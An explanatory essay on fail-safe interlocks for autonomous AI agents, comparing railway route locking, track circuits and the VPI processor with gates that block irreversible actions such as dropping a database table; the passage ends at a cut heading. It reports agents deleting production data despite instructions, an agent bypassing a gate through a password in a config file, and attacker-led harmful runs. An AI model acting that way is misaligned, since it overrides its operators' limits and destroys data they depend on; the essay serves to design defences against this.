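# Fail-safe interlocks for long-running autonomous agents

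## Irreversible actions, unattended agents and what an interlock is

An interlock is a mechanism, outside the control of whoever is acting, that blocks an action until there is proof that stated conditions hold. Railways and chemical plants have relied on interlocks for generations. Engineers are now building similar mechanisms for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose a sequence of actions and carry them out through tools.

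A company wants to move its customer records to a new database. An engineer gives an agent the job in the evening and goes home. The agent creates a new table, copies the rows across and compares the copy with the original. At 3 a.m., with nobody watching, it deletes the old table and everything in it. If the comparison was sound, the migration is finished by morning. But if the agent only counted rows, and the phone number column in the new table is empty, it has deleted the only copy of the phone numbers.

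Until the drop, the engineer could have thrown away a bad copy and started again. In *Stop Means Stop*, a study of the stop controls in agent software, Khan (2026) calls the point after which the actor can no longer withdraw an effect alone the commit point. An email reaches its commit point when the sender's software hands it off for delivery, and a purchase does when a request captures the payment. Drafting the email and asking for permission to send it both come before the commit point. In PostgreSQL, a common database, the agent can take back a drop command until it confirms the transaction, so the commit point is the confirmation.

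### What can be undone

Some commit points matter much more than others. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether they can be undone or offset. A reversible action, such as renaming a file or setting a flag, has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no inverse, but a later action can offset it. For example, a traveller can cancel a ticket for a fee, and a shop that charged a card twice can refund one payment, though the customer went without the money in the meantime and both entries stay on the statement. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only backup or settling a financial transaction, can't be undone or offset, except at a prohibitive cost.

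The scheme is older than language models. Zhai and colleagues trace it to the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into steps, pairs each step with a compensating one, and runs the compensations in reverse order after a failure. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on screening agents' tool calls, cites a related definition from planning theory, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. Neither definition refers to the actor's capability, a point Zhai and colleagues emphasize. For example, a better model still cannot unsend a delivered email.

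A command's class depends on the circumstances in which it runs. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration, and the 3 a.m. drop can fail all of them even at a company that makes a backup every night. First, somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, but the midnight backup lacks the customers who signed up at one. Second, the actor must be able to restore that state without another person's help, but only an administrator, who is asleep, holds the key to the backups. Third, no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state, but at 3:15 the billing program read the new table and sent out four thousand invoices.

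Undoing an agent's work can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, undoing the work meant dropping a table that the agent had created. When someone else had added a row to the table in the meantime, dropping the table deleted that row too, and the database looked exactly as it had before the agent began.

### What an interlock does

An interlock for the migration would sit between the agent and the database. It would refuse the drop until it had verified for itself that every column of every row matched and that nothing had written to the old table since the comparison. It would also refuse if a record was missing or a reply was unreadable. Railway interlocking similarly keeps a signal at red until the equipment has proved the route ahead safe. In software, the equivalent is usually called a gate, a component that must admit an action before it takes effect.

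A system's safe state is the engineering term for the condition it should enter when something breaks. On a railway, that is all signals at red. For the migration, it is the old table staying where it is, which takes up some disk space. Often the safe state is harder to identify. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk AI systems to "a halt in a safe state", but Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies stop running machines, objects that the rules rarely settle what counts as a safe state. If someone halts the agent when the website already writes to the new table and the billing program still reads the old one, the company is arguably worse off than if the agent had carried on.

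A fail-safe design can still fail, but the faults its builders could foresee lead to the safe state. Railway engineers distinguish a right-side failure, which leaves the system safe, from a wrong-side failure, which leaves it less safe than it appears. If the gate loses its connection to the database, cannot compare the tables and blocks a drop that would have been fine, that is a right-side failure, and someone will soon complain about it. A wrong-side failure occurs if the gate reads last week's comparison by mistake, finds a match and opens, which can continue for months because nothing looks wrong.

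Software engineers use two narrower terms for what happens when the checking component is broken or unreachable. A gate that fails closed refuses the action, and a gate that fails open allows it. Someone has to choose between them, even if only when writing the code that handles a timeout, and failing open is tempting because work continues. Failing closed is almost always right for a deletion, but it may not be for a command that restarts a crashed server.

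None of this helps if the agent can bypass the gate. An interlock therefore needs complete mediation, a computer security term meaning that every route to an effect passes through the gate. Suppose the agent's migration tool goes through the gate, but the agent can also open a command line and find the database password in a configuration file. It can then change the database without going through the gate, so the gate is not an interlock. Khan, who built a gate of this kind, makes its guarantees conditional on complete mediation.

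People often rely on weaker safeguards to do an interlock's job. The most common is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never delete production data". This changes how likely the model is to issue a forbidden command, but it can't stop the command once the model has issued it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Another company, PocketOS, also lost live data because of an agent.

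A permission is stronger because the database enforces it, but it determines who may do something and is usually set well in advance. The agent needed the right to drop tables to finish the job, and it had that right at 3 a.m. whether the copy was good or bad. An interlock allows or blocks the drop depending on the state of the tables at that moment.

An alarm works only if the person who hears it acts, and even people at the scene sometimes don't. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The engineer in the migration example is asleep, so an alarm would have to wake them before they could act.

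### The two errors of a gate

Any gate can go wrong by admitting a harmful action or by refusing a harmless one. Perez describes the same two errors with an escalator's stop button, which people may fail to press when they should or press without cause, and a sudden stop can itself injure riders. Because a gate never has complete information, a stricter rule stops more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. A gate that refuses every table drop prevents the loss of any table, but it also prevents migrations from finishing. Needless refusals can also weaken oversight later, since people who answer forty pointless queries a night will probably stop reading them.

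Waghmare and Sufi measured this using recorded runs of an agent on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They worked out where different gating rules would have made the agent stop and ask a person. In 29 runs, an attacker had got the agent to do something harmful that the researchers could trace to a particular action. Another 1,209 runs were harmless.

| Rule | Harmful actions stopped (of 29) | Interruptions in 1,209 harmless runs |
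|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask according to whether an action reads or writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Also track whether the session has read data that a later action could send out | 29 | 1,904 |

Moving from the first rule to the second doubles the catches but adds about 800 interruptions. Moving from the second to the third seems to add catches with almost no extra interruptions. The third rule uses a fact that the other two do not, and better information can reduce one kind of error without adding much to the other. It is less clear how far to trust this result, because 29 cases are few and all eleven extra catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. If such visits count as ordinary reading, the third rule's catches drop back to 18.

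Designers can also reserve the strictest checks for the calls that most need them. *MemTX* (2026), a design for agents that store what they have learned, uses the gate only before irreversible calls. A refund, for instance, waits until the customer's eligibility is settled. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts any call it does not recognise in the strictest class, which leads to more needless refusals but lets fewer dangerous calls through.

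*Cordon* (2026), which proposes treating an agent's whole task as one transaction, points out that a later check has more evidence but may come too late to prevent damage. The gate on an irreversible action therefore has to decide before the action runs, with less evidence than a later check would have.

### How long agents run, and on what

In early 2026 most agents still worked in short bursts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds between human turns. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

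By the end of the year, people were describing agents that run with hardly any human turns. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a developer's machine that starts an agent session five times a day. The agents work through eight code repositories, repairing failing tests and building features he requested the night before. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely. They are idle most of the time, and when an event arrives they act without direct supervision. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes tasks that last days or weeks. In its example, an agent orders parts for a factory, waits two days for a manager to approve the price and then waits three weeks for the goods.

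The better-known figures on task length measure how long a task takes a person, and an agent may need far less time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds the best models finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, with that length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This figure does indicate how large a job people can now hand over at once.

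Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. About half were for software engineering. The rest included retrieving patients' medical records and trading cryptocurrency, though Anthropic could not tell which of these actions were simulated. Some agents deployed fixes to live websites. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, as classified by Anthropic's own model.

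If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one irreversible action. In practice, irreversible calls tend to cluster, so the figure is rough, but long runs plainly reach commit points that short ones don't. Newer models can't be relied on to handle those points properly. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen faster. They exclude their safety measure from the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still score well on average.

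Information also becomes outdated during a long run. The agent compared the tables at one o'clock and dropped the old one at three. If a customer changed her address in between, the correct address may have been only in the dropped table. In Prakash's example, the supplier can raise the price after the agent has placed the order.

A process that runs for hours or weeks will crash, and its replacement has to work out what the first one had already done. It may find a note that the comparison passed but be unable to tell that the note refers to an earlier copy. Anthropic's guide warns that two events arriving together can start competing runs, and that a crash can lose an event entirely.

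The longer the run, the less likely a person is to notice a mistake. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026), a software trainer and sceptic, says that when he looks into long unattended runs that their owners call successful, he usually finds broken code the owners have not spotted.

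Holloran's agents may well produce some of that too, but they only propose changes, which he reviews and merges himself. The agent in the migration had no such review between its own check and dropping the old table. Someone at the screen might have spotted the empty column. Without that person, a machine has to do the checking, and it can also break. This gate must therefore be built so that a fault in the agent, in the gate or in the link between them leaves the old table in place. Railways faced a similar problem with trains in the nineteenth century.

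## Railway route locking: how stop became the default

Railways created a safety problem when they moved the controls away from the track. At first a railwayman walked to each set of points, the movable rails that steer a train at a junction, and shifted them by hand. To save the walking, companies gathered the levers in a raised cabin and ran rods and wires out to the points and signals. *Principles of Interlocking*, a history of these mechanical frames, describes the dangers that followed. A signalman could easily pull the wrong lever, and he was too far away to see whether the points had closed properly. Most combinations of lever positions were useless, and many were dangerous.

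### Lever frames

In 1843 Charles Hutton Gregory arranged the foot pedals that worked the signals at Bricklayers' Arms Junction, in London, so that pressing one obstructed the others. The scheme did not include the points, which men still worked on the ground. In 1859 a government inspector, Colonel Yolland, refused to approve the junction at Willesden until its signals depended on its points. Austin Chambers met this demand by making each point lever move a metal plate with holes in it. A signal's rod had to pass through all the plates. If any points lay the wrong way, a hole was out of line and the signalman could not change the signal from stop to proceed.

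James Deakin's design of 1870 did the same job with notches and wedges. Each lever drives a flat steel blade with a notch in its edge. A sliding bar with a wedge at each end lies between the blades of two conflicting signals, and it only fits if one wedge sits in a notch. Pulling the first lever pushes the wedge out of that lever's notch and slides the bar across, so the other wedge enters the second lever's notch. The second lever then won't move, however hard the signalman pulls it, because the first blade stops the bar from sliding back. Putting the first lever back frees the second.

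The lock has to engage early in a lever's stroke. If it engages only at the end, the signalman can pull two conflicting levers part of the way over, which some early designers overlooked. Good frames therefore did all their locking in the first part of a lever's movement and all their unlocking in the last part. Later frames drove the locks from the catch handle, which the signalman squeezes before the lever can move, so the conflicting levers were locked before any signal or points moved.

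Frames also lock levers in the pulled position. Once a signal is clear, the signalman can't shift the points beyond it until he has put the signal back to stop.

But a lever frame checks levers only against each other and has no information about where the trains are. To prevent rear-end collisions, early railways separated trains by time. LMS Railway Archive's *Train Signalling* describes how staff let a second train follow after an agreed interval, assuming the first had got clear. The block system separated trains by distance instead. It divided the line into stretches, and a signalman could admit a train to a stretch only after the signalman at the next box had reported by telegraph that the previous train had left it.

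### Armagh

In 1889 the line from Armagh to Newry, in the north of Ireland, still ran without the block system. The government required the system only on new lines, and this one had opened in 1864. On 12 June an excursion train full of Sunday-school children stalled on a long incline outside Armagh, about two hundred yards short of the top. Elliott, the railway clerk in charge of the train, decided to take it over the summit in two parts, and his men uncoupled it behind the fifth of its fifteen vehicles.

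The train had non-automatic brakes on every vehicle. The engine sucked air out of a pipe running the length of the train, and the vacuum pulled the brakes on. Parting the pipe let air back in and released the brakes, leaving only a hand brake in the last carriage and some stones under the wheels to hold the rear ten vehicles. They began to roll as the driver prepared to move the front part, and after about a mile and a half they hit the ordinary passenger train, which had left Armagh about twenty minutes after the excursion. By the time Major-General Hutchinson reported to the government in July, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged fifteen or under.

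Hutchinson's Board of Trade report, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, shows that the company's rule book already covered the situation. A guard had to walk back 1,200 yards at once to stop any following train. With a heavy train on an incline, he was not to leave his van until he was certain his brake would hold. Elliott called the guard down to place stones, and nobody went back. These rules had the same weakness as an instruction in an agent's prompt, because nothing enforced them.

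Hutchinson then tested a similar train on the same incline. The hand brake held the ten vehicles easily, even when the front part of the train bumped them. He concluded that on the day either the guard had not applied the brake fully or a passenger riding in the brake compartment had meddled with it. With an automatic brake, neither would have mattered, because vacuum holds the brakes off, and when the pipe parts, air rushes in and applies them on every vehicle. Hutchinson thought such a brake would almost certainly have prevented the collision. He thought the block system would have reduced the deaths without necessarily preventing them, because it would have kept the second train at Armagh station, where the runaway carriages would have hit it at a lower speed.

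Six days after the accident, an MP pointed out in the Commons that government inspectors had been recommending automatic brakes since 1877, in their reports on many hundreds of accidents (*HC Deb 18 June 1889 vol 337 cc118-9*). Later that year, Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which allowed the Board of Trade to order any company to adopt the block system, to interlock its points and signals, and to fit its passenger trains with brakes that were "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action". The Act set no deadline. The measures became compulsory for a company when the Board ordered them, and the Board had to consider the company's traffic first.

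### The track circuit

The block system still depended on a signalman noticing that a train had gone. An American inventor, William Robinson, had already found a way to detect this automatically through the track. *Dr William Robinson's Enduring Contribution to Railway Safety and Productivity* (Szacsvay, 2023) dates Robinson's patent to August 1872 and describes the closed track circuit as the basis of most signalling since.

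Engineers divide the line into sections and insulate the rails of each section from those of the next. At one end of a section, a battery applies a low voltage across the two rails. At the other end, the rails connect to a relay, an electromagnet that lifts a small iron arm called an armature. While the section is empty, current flows along one rail, through the relay's coil and back along the other. This holds the armature up, which keeps a set of contacts closed. The signal can show green only if current reaches it through those contacts.

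When a train enters a section of track, its wheels and axles connect one rail to the other. Most of the current then flows through them and bypasses the relay coil. The armature drops, the contacts open, and the signal goes to red.

If a wire to the rails snaps, the battery fails or the coil burns out, the current stops and the armature drops. The signaller then sees an occupied section where there is no train, and trains wait until somebody finds the fault. If Robinson had wired the circuit so that a train switched the current on, a snapped wire would have looked the same as an empty track.

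Under the closed-circuit principle, a train has permission to proceed only while a current flows, so anything that interrupts the current ends that permission. The automatic brake works the same way, with a vacuum in place of the current.

The Swiss signalling engineer Oehler (1967), in *Continental Practice and Policy on Fail Safe*, explained the reasoning for making stop the default. More reliable parts fail less often, but they still fail, and an average can't be used to predict when the next failure will come. He therefore accepted that parts would fail and asked for circuits in which a failure could forbid a movement but never permit one.

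Oehler also required each failure to show itself by withholding a permission that somebody expects to get. Otherwise a hidden fault can remain for months until another one combines with it. He therefore wanted every continuous indication to go off and on again during each working cycle. A relay that has stayed up for months may be indicating an empty track, or it may be stuck. In his example, a signal behind a train cannot clear again until the next signal has turned red to protect that train, which happens only if the track relay there has dropped. If the relay sticks, the signal behind stays red and someone comes to look. A second fault can then combine with the first only during the short time before the repair.

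### Why the relay falls

All of this depends on the armature dropping when the current stops. In the relays with the strictest requirements, a heavy armature falls under its own weight, according to *Use of Signalling Relays* (2018), a technical report from the International Union of Railways (UIC). Builders rely on gravity because a spring can break. Two of the standards that the report compares require gravity alone for these relays, while an older one lets a spring help.

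The contacts could also weld together and hold the armature up. Designers can make them from silver and carbon, which hardly ever weld, or accept contacts that might weld and check after each operation that the relay has dropped. The check works by routing the next step of the circuit through a contact that closes only when the armature is down. This typically takes 20% to 50% more contacts, according to UIC. Checking seems safer, since silver-and-carbon contacts can still weld. Oehler showed his audience a photograph of one that a lightning strike had welded shut.

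The principle protects against a missing current much better than against current that arrives from the wrong place. Before the Clapham Junction collision of 1988, a loose wire fed a relay that should have dropped. In the discussion after Oehler's paper, a signalling engineer named Reynolds described another case, in which British Rail was testing an electronic train detector that used a track loop tuned to a set frequency. One cold night the loop drifted out of tune and showed a train where there was none, which was a right-side (safe) failure. A passing technician retuned it to stop the nuisance. By day the loop drifted back and again showed a train. Then a real vehicle rolled onto the loop and shifted the tuning just enough for the relay to pick up. The detector, which had failed safely before the adjustment, now reported an empty track with a vehicle standing on it.

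### A stop that anyone on the line can make

A track circuit cannot distinguish a train from any other connection between the rails, so a crew can use it to stop traffic. They carry a track circuit operating clip, a short wire with a clamp at each end, and fix it across the two rails. The relay drops, the section shows as occupied, and the signals protecting it turn red. Perez points out that none of these steps requires anyone to make a decision.

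The clip took over much of the work of the detonator, a small explosive charge that a guard strapped to the rail to warn the next driver. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying detonators. A driver who heard the bang and then saw no further signal had to treat the lack of one as a danger signal. Faster trains needed more room to stop, so guards had to walk farther.

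The *GERT8000 HB2 Iss 2* (2015) handbook from Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) required staff protecting an unsafe line to place a clip on each affected track straight away, except on lines with a fourth rail. If they could not reach the signaller, they also had to lay three detonators two kilometres away. Under the revised rules for train accidents, which came into force in June 2026, the driver makes an emergency radio call first. According to RSSB's *Briefing Leaflet* (2026), a driver who has spoken to the signaller no longer needs to place clips unless asked, but one who has not got through must place them before going to another cab or to find the signaller.

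### One route from request to release

By the late twentieth century, signallers worked from a panel of buttons, and computers had begun to replace the relays behind it. The conditions stayed much the same. *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* (Morley, 1996) sets out the rules for one small junction under British Rail's computer, Solid State Interlocking. The example route, R28, takes an eastbound train from signal S2 to signal S8 over three track sections (T4, T6 and T7) and two sets of points (P2 and P3). Points have two positions, normal and reverse, and R28 needs P2 reverse and P3 normal.

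Morley gives the rules in a compact signalling language. In plain words they come to this, where a "path" is one way across one track section in one direction:

```
On a request for R28:
  if    P2 is reverse, or free to move there
        P3 is normal, or free to move there
        the opposing path over T4 is free
        the opposing path over T7 is free
  then  set R28
        call P2 to reverse and P3 to normal
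        lock the eastbound paths over T4, T6 and T7

Let S2 show green only while:
        R28 is locked
        P2 and P3 are detected in position
        the conflicting signals S4, S7 and S9 are red
        T4, T6 and T7 are empty

Free the path over T4 when R28 is no longer set and T4 is empty
Free the path over T6 when the path over T4 is free and T6 is empty
Free the path over T7 when the path over T6 is free and T7 is empty
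```

The signaller makes the request by pressing the button for S2 and then the one for S8. The computer runs the first rule without interruption, so no other request can be processed between the test and the lock. If any condition fails, the computer discards the whole request rather than queuing it or carrying out the part that was possible. The points stay where they were, S2 stays red, and the signaller can press the buttons again later.

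If every condition holds, the route is locked, but the signal stays red because the computer has only commanded the points to move. It must then prove the route, which means checking that its commands were carried out. Electrical contacts at the points detect their actual position, and another circuit checks that current is flowing through the signal lamps, since a driver can't read a dark signal. S2 changes to green only after this proof. The computer then recalculates what S2 should show at least once every second. If the points lose contact or a section ahead becomes occupied, the next calculation returns the signal to red.

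R28 stops being set when the train passes S2, and its paths are then unlocked one at a time. Each path stays locked until its section is empty and the path behind it has been unlocked. The second condition is needed because T7 is empty while the train is still on T4 and about to need T7. This order of release also lets the request rule use few tests. If a westbound train has passed signal S9 on its way to T7 but has not reached it, the opposing path over T7 is still locked for that train, so a request for R28 fails on that one condition, however far away the train is.

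The signaller can therefore ask for anything. Two conflicting requests made a second apart do no harm, since the first locks the paths and the second fails. British Rail did not treat the computers that handled the buttons as safety-critical. An automatic route-setting program can replace the signaller, and its requests go through the same rules. The interlocking does not need a competent operator to be safe, which is probably its most useful feature for software agents.

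The computer does need correct rules. If someone leaves the T7 test out of R28, it will lock two trains onto the same track. Engineers write these rules separately for each station, and there are far too many combinations of trains, points and requests to test them all. Morley wrote software that proved some of the safety properties automatically. He also found design flaws in how neighbouring interlockings agreed on a route that crossed their shared boundary, and a small change that would fix those flaws.

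### The same rule for a table

The agent that migrated the customer database compared the tables at one o'clock and dropped the old one at three. In railway terms, it proved the route first and never locked it. A rule modelled on R28 would reverse that order:

```
On a request to drop the old table:
  if    no other job holds a lock on either table
        no program still reads or writes the old table
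  then  mark the drop as pending
        lock both tables against changes

Let the drop run only while:
        both locks hold
        every column of every row, read since the locks went on, matches

Free both tables when the database shows that the drop
        has finished or has been rolled back
```

At 3 a.m. the agent asks to drop the table. The gate finds both tables free, locks them and compares them itself. The comparison fails because the phone number column in the new table is empty, so the gate discards the request and releases the locks. The agent can repeat the request as often as it likes. Its own note that the comparison passed does not affect the gate's decision, much as the signaller's belief that the points have moved cannot turn S2 green.

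PostgreSQL, the database from the earlier example, has a safe default much like the one gravity gives railway equipment. The gate can take the locks, compare the tables and drop the old one inside a single transaction. If the gate crashes or loses its connection before committing, the database rolls the transaction back and the old table remains. If the gate sends the commit but the reply gets lost, the table may or may not have been dropped, so the gate has to check before it reports anything or lets another job proceed.

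The locks prevent anyone from signing up or changing an address while the comparison runs, which could take hours on a large table. The engineer could keep the one o'clock comparison as a first pass and have the database record every later change, so that the gate rechecks only the changed rows while the locks are held. That adds software that could fail, so the gate would have to treat a missing or incomplete record of changes as a failed comparison.

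The condition about other programs is harder to satisfy. A track circuit detects any train anywhere in its section. A database can list the programs currently connected, but it can't detect a sales report that runs on the first of each month and still uses the old table. The closest equivalent to the railway default would be to treat the table as occupied until the owner of every program that has ever used it has confirmed the move. That would delay many harmless drops, and someone would be tempted to loosen the rule.

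Even if the gate checks the right conditions, it is still a program. A relay that loses its current drops to its safe position, but no comparable mechanism makes a faulty program default to refusal. Railway engineers faced this problem when they began to replace relays with processors.

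## Vital logic on a single processor: the VPI interlocking

Nearly every fault in a track relay makes it drop, but a processor can fail in either direction. A transistor can fail on as easily as off, a memory bit can stick at 1 or at 0, and a crashed program leaves its outputs as they were, which may mean a green signal. In *Safety of Vital Control and Communication Systems in Guided Ground Transportation*, a study for the US government, Reich and Bessoir (1993) add that inspectors could see the safety rules of older equipment in its wiring or in the shape of its locking pieces. In a computer the rules are a stored program, which nobody can verify by looking at it.

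The American manufacturer General Railway Signal (GRS) first tried using two computers. At a transport exhibition in 1972, it ran small driverless vehicles that could move only while two minicomputers running the same program produced identical results. Shook (1986), in *Microprocessors in Fail-Safe Systems*, recalls that the company was not fully satisfied, and that engineers on a later project worried about how to show that two complex, identical programs were correct. GRS also could not have sold its smaller devices at a competitive price with more than one processor in each, because most North American interlockings were small and several suppliers competed for them. GRS settled on a single processor, while European makers mostly used several that checked or outvoted one another.

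Critics objected that nobody can predict every way a microprocessor might fail internally. Shook accepted that this might be true but thought it didn't matter, because engineers can list the bad results without knowing their causes. The processor might use a wrong or outdated input, skip part of the program, or read a data table that has changed in memory. An output might also be on because a component has failed. GRS designed a check for each of these results.

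### One second of work

The result was the Vital Processor Interlocking, or VPI. Railway engineers call equipment vital if its failure could endanger a train. In *Fail-Safe Microprocessor Interlocking* (1984), Rutherford describes a cycle of exactly one second in which VPI reads its inputs, evaluates its rules and sets its outputs.

Each input is a pair of terminals that carries a voltage while some condition holds, such as track section T6 being empty. An ordinary program would read the input as a single bit, which a short circuit could easily set falsely. VPI instead sends a 32-bit pattern, called a test word, through the input circuit. If the voltage is present, the circuit returns the pattern with every bit flipped. In an eight-bit version, 11100000 would come back as 00011111. Without the voltage, the pattern does not come back. According to Reich and Bessoir, a broken circuit produces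 a steady on, a steady off or the original pattern, so it can't be mistaken for a live input.

The reversed pattern is the code for TRUE, and each input has its own TRUE code. None of these codes is stored in permanent memory, so the program has to rebuild each one every second by passing a test word through a live input. The FALSE codes are stored there, because a program that uses one by mistake only makes the system more restrictive.

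The test words have to be in memory, and a faulty program that reversed one would get a TRUE code without reading the input. In *Vital processor implemented with non-vital hardware*, the patent on the method, Rutherford prevents this by storing the words so that no single location contains a complete one. The program tests a group of inputs together, sending one bit to each at a time, so the table holds the first bit of every word, then the second bit of every word, and so on.

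Engineers write the interlocking rules as Boolean expressions, which combine conditions with AND, OR and NOT. The earlier rule for signal S2 becomes nine conditions joined by AND, covering the route lock, two sets of points, three conflicting signals and three track sections.

The program first checks the bit in each code that distinguishes true from false. If any condition is false, so is the result. If all nine bits indicate true, the program feeds the full codes into a circuit that mixes each one into a running total. Only the right nine codes in the right order produce the TRUE code for "S2 green", which is not in memory either. The program then repeats the calculation in a second channel, with different codes and a different mixing rule, and S2 can be green only if both channels give TRUE.

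### Checkwords and the relay

The program also has to show that it did all this properly. Each group of tests produces a number called a checkword, which is correct only if the tests ran and passed. Once a second, a main set of checkwords certifies that the program erased the previous cycle's data, used only current data, ran on schedule and has not changed in memory. Every 50 milliseconds, another set certifies the outputs. A sensor on each output detects whether current is flowing, and any output that is on must have a TRUE result from both channels.

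The main processor sends its checkwords for checking to a second processor, the vital driver, which has no information about trains or signals. The driver converts a correct main set of checkwords into 20 tokens. It uses one token with each correct set of output checkwords to generate 50 milliseconds of signal, so the tokens last until the next main set arrives.

The signal is a 10 kHz square wave that pulses 500 times a second. Filters let through only that pattern, and the resulting current keeps a vital relay energized. The outputs get power only through that relay's contacts. If a transistor in the driver sticks on, it produces a steady voltage, which the filters block. Engineers call this a dynamic output, because permission depends on a signal that keeps changing. *Railway control signal dynamic output interlocking systems*, a 1980 application in the records of the European Patent Office,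 had already used this idea, with an alternating signal for potentially unsafe settings of points and signals and a steady one for safe settings.

Reich and Bessoir report that VPI removes power from the outputs within 140 milliseconds of detecting a potentially unsafe failure. This last step is the same as in a track circuit.

### Three faults

Suppose S2 is green and the program freezes. The output for S2 stays switched on, but no new checkwords reach the driver. The driver may have tokens left from the last main set, but it can't use them without new output checkwords, so the driver's signal ends within 50 milliseconds. The relay drops and S2 loses power. A program stuck in a loop might instead send the last checkwords repeatedly. To guard against this, both processors in the patent's design alter each checkword by an amount that changes every 50 milliseconds, so an old one no longer matches.

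In the second case, a train is standing on T6 and a memory bit is stuck at 1. If a single bit recorded whether T6 was empty, the computer could clear S2 and let another train run into the back of the first. In VPI the codes for TRUE and FALSE differ in at least 14 of their 32 bits. The stuck bit may pass the program's first check, but when the program mixes in the damaged code, the result is not a valid code and the program substitutes FALSE. Damage that happened to produce a valid code would still have to produce the right one. A random 32-bit pattern has about a one in four billion chance of matching a particular code. Real faults are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but Shook confirms that longer codes make a wrong-side failure less likely.

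A stale input is harder to catch than a corrupt one because its code is still valid. If a train enters T6 and the program fails to read the inputs again, the previous second's code for "T6 empty" is still in working memory. VPI therefore has to erase the old codes every cycle, and the erasure produces its own checkword. If the program skips the erasure, the checkword is wrong and the relay drops. If it erases the codes but skips the reading, it has no TRUE code to use.

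When an input returns a garbled code, the patent allows the designer to have the program keep the last good value for one or two cycles before switching to FALSE. This presumably stops a moment of electrical noise from turning signals red, but a rule may briefly run on old information.

### Rules that are wrong to begin with

All of this shows that the computer followed its rules. Rutherford requires the rules themselves to be "primordially safe", meaning that the railway operates safely if the computer evaluates them correctly. Writing such rules remains the signal engineer's job. If the T7 condition is missing from the rule for S2, VPI will still produce every checkword. Reich and Bessoir point out that VPI can't detect such a mistake, any more than relays or levers could.

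They also examined the mistakes a technician could make when replacing a circuit board. Most leave the relay down or disable some function. One exception is fitting memory chips from another station. The chips carry a revision number that must match the wiring, but there are only 62 numbers, so two stations may share one. If their equipment is also wired similarly, the system may run with the wrong station's rules. Another is setting a safety timer too short, which a technician can detect only by timing it with a separate clock.

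Railways rely on procedure to deal with these gaps. GRS supplied a program that reconstructed the rules from the finished chips so engineers could compare them with the originals. This comparison catches errors in translation, but not errors in the original rules. *VPI Simulation Environment* (Straatman, de Jong and van Dijk, 2002) describes splitting the validation of each Dutch yard's rules into two processes.

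The inputs share a weakness with relays, since a test word proves that the terminals have voltage but not that the voltage came from the right source.

A migration gate built as carefully as VPI could likewise pass every internal check and still delete the only good copy of the data if its rule only counts rows.

### Permission that expires

VPI suggests a better way to handle the agent's note that the comparison passed. The note is a TRUE value in permanent storage, so any program that reads it gets the same answer however old the note is. A gate could instead let a small separate program control permission to drop tables. That program would issue a random number at the start of each attempt, and the comparing program would have to return a digest for each table, a short value calculated from that number and every row in the table. If the digests matched, the small program would permit the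 drop for the next few seconds. A crashed comparison would return no digests, and the small program would reject digests from an earlier attempt because they were calculated from a different number.

Software engineers already use simpler mechanisms in which permission expires. One is the watchdog timer, a hardware circuit that restarts a computer unless a program keeps writing to it. *The Linux Watchdog driver API* (Weingel, 2002) describes a basic version that switches itself off when the program closes its connection. A crash can also close the connection, so the watchdog may be off when it is needed. Some drivers therefore offer a setting that keeps the watchdog on once it has started. Others switch it off only if the program sends the letter V just before closing the connection.

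A basic watchdog also shows only that the loop writing to it every ten seconds is running. Everything else on the machine may have failed. Weingel suggests checking before each write that a web server still responds. VPI goes further, since its program can't produce the renewal without doing the work. By contrast, an agent that reports every minute that it is alive has not shown that it compared anything.

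A lease applies expiry to shared data. *FaTLease* (Hupfeld, Kolbeck and colleagues, 2008) defines it as a token that gives its owner exclusive access to a resource for a set time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the mechanism for computers that keep local copies of shared files. While one computer holds a lease on a file, others must get its permission to change the file or wait for the lease to run out. If the holder crashes, the others have to wait, but no computer works from a wrong copy. Short leases keep that delay small, and *Leases* recommends terms of around ten seconds. The method depends on the computers' clocks agreeing closely.

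The migration gate could hold its table locks as leases, which expire on their own, so that a crash at 3 a.m. would not block new customers until morning. But a lease also expires if the gate has only stalled. Suppose the lease runs out at 3:01, another program changes the old table at 3:02, and the gate resumes at 3:03 and sends the command to drop it. The database has to check the lease when the command arrives, because a stalled program may resume without checking the time. VPI's relay is similarly placed at the outputs, where it can cut their power whatever the processor is doing.

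### Ten minutes to confirm

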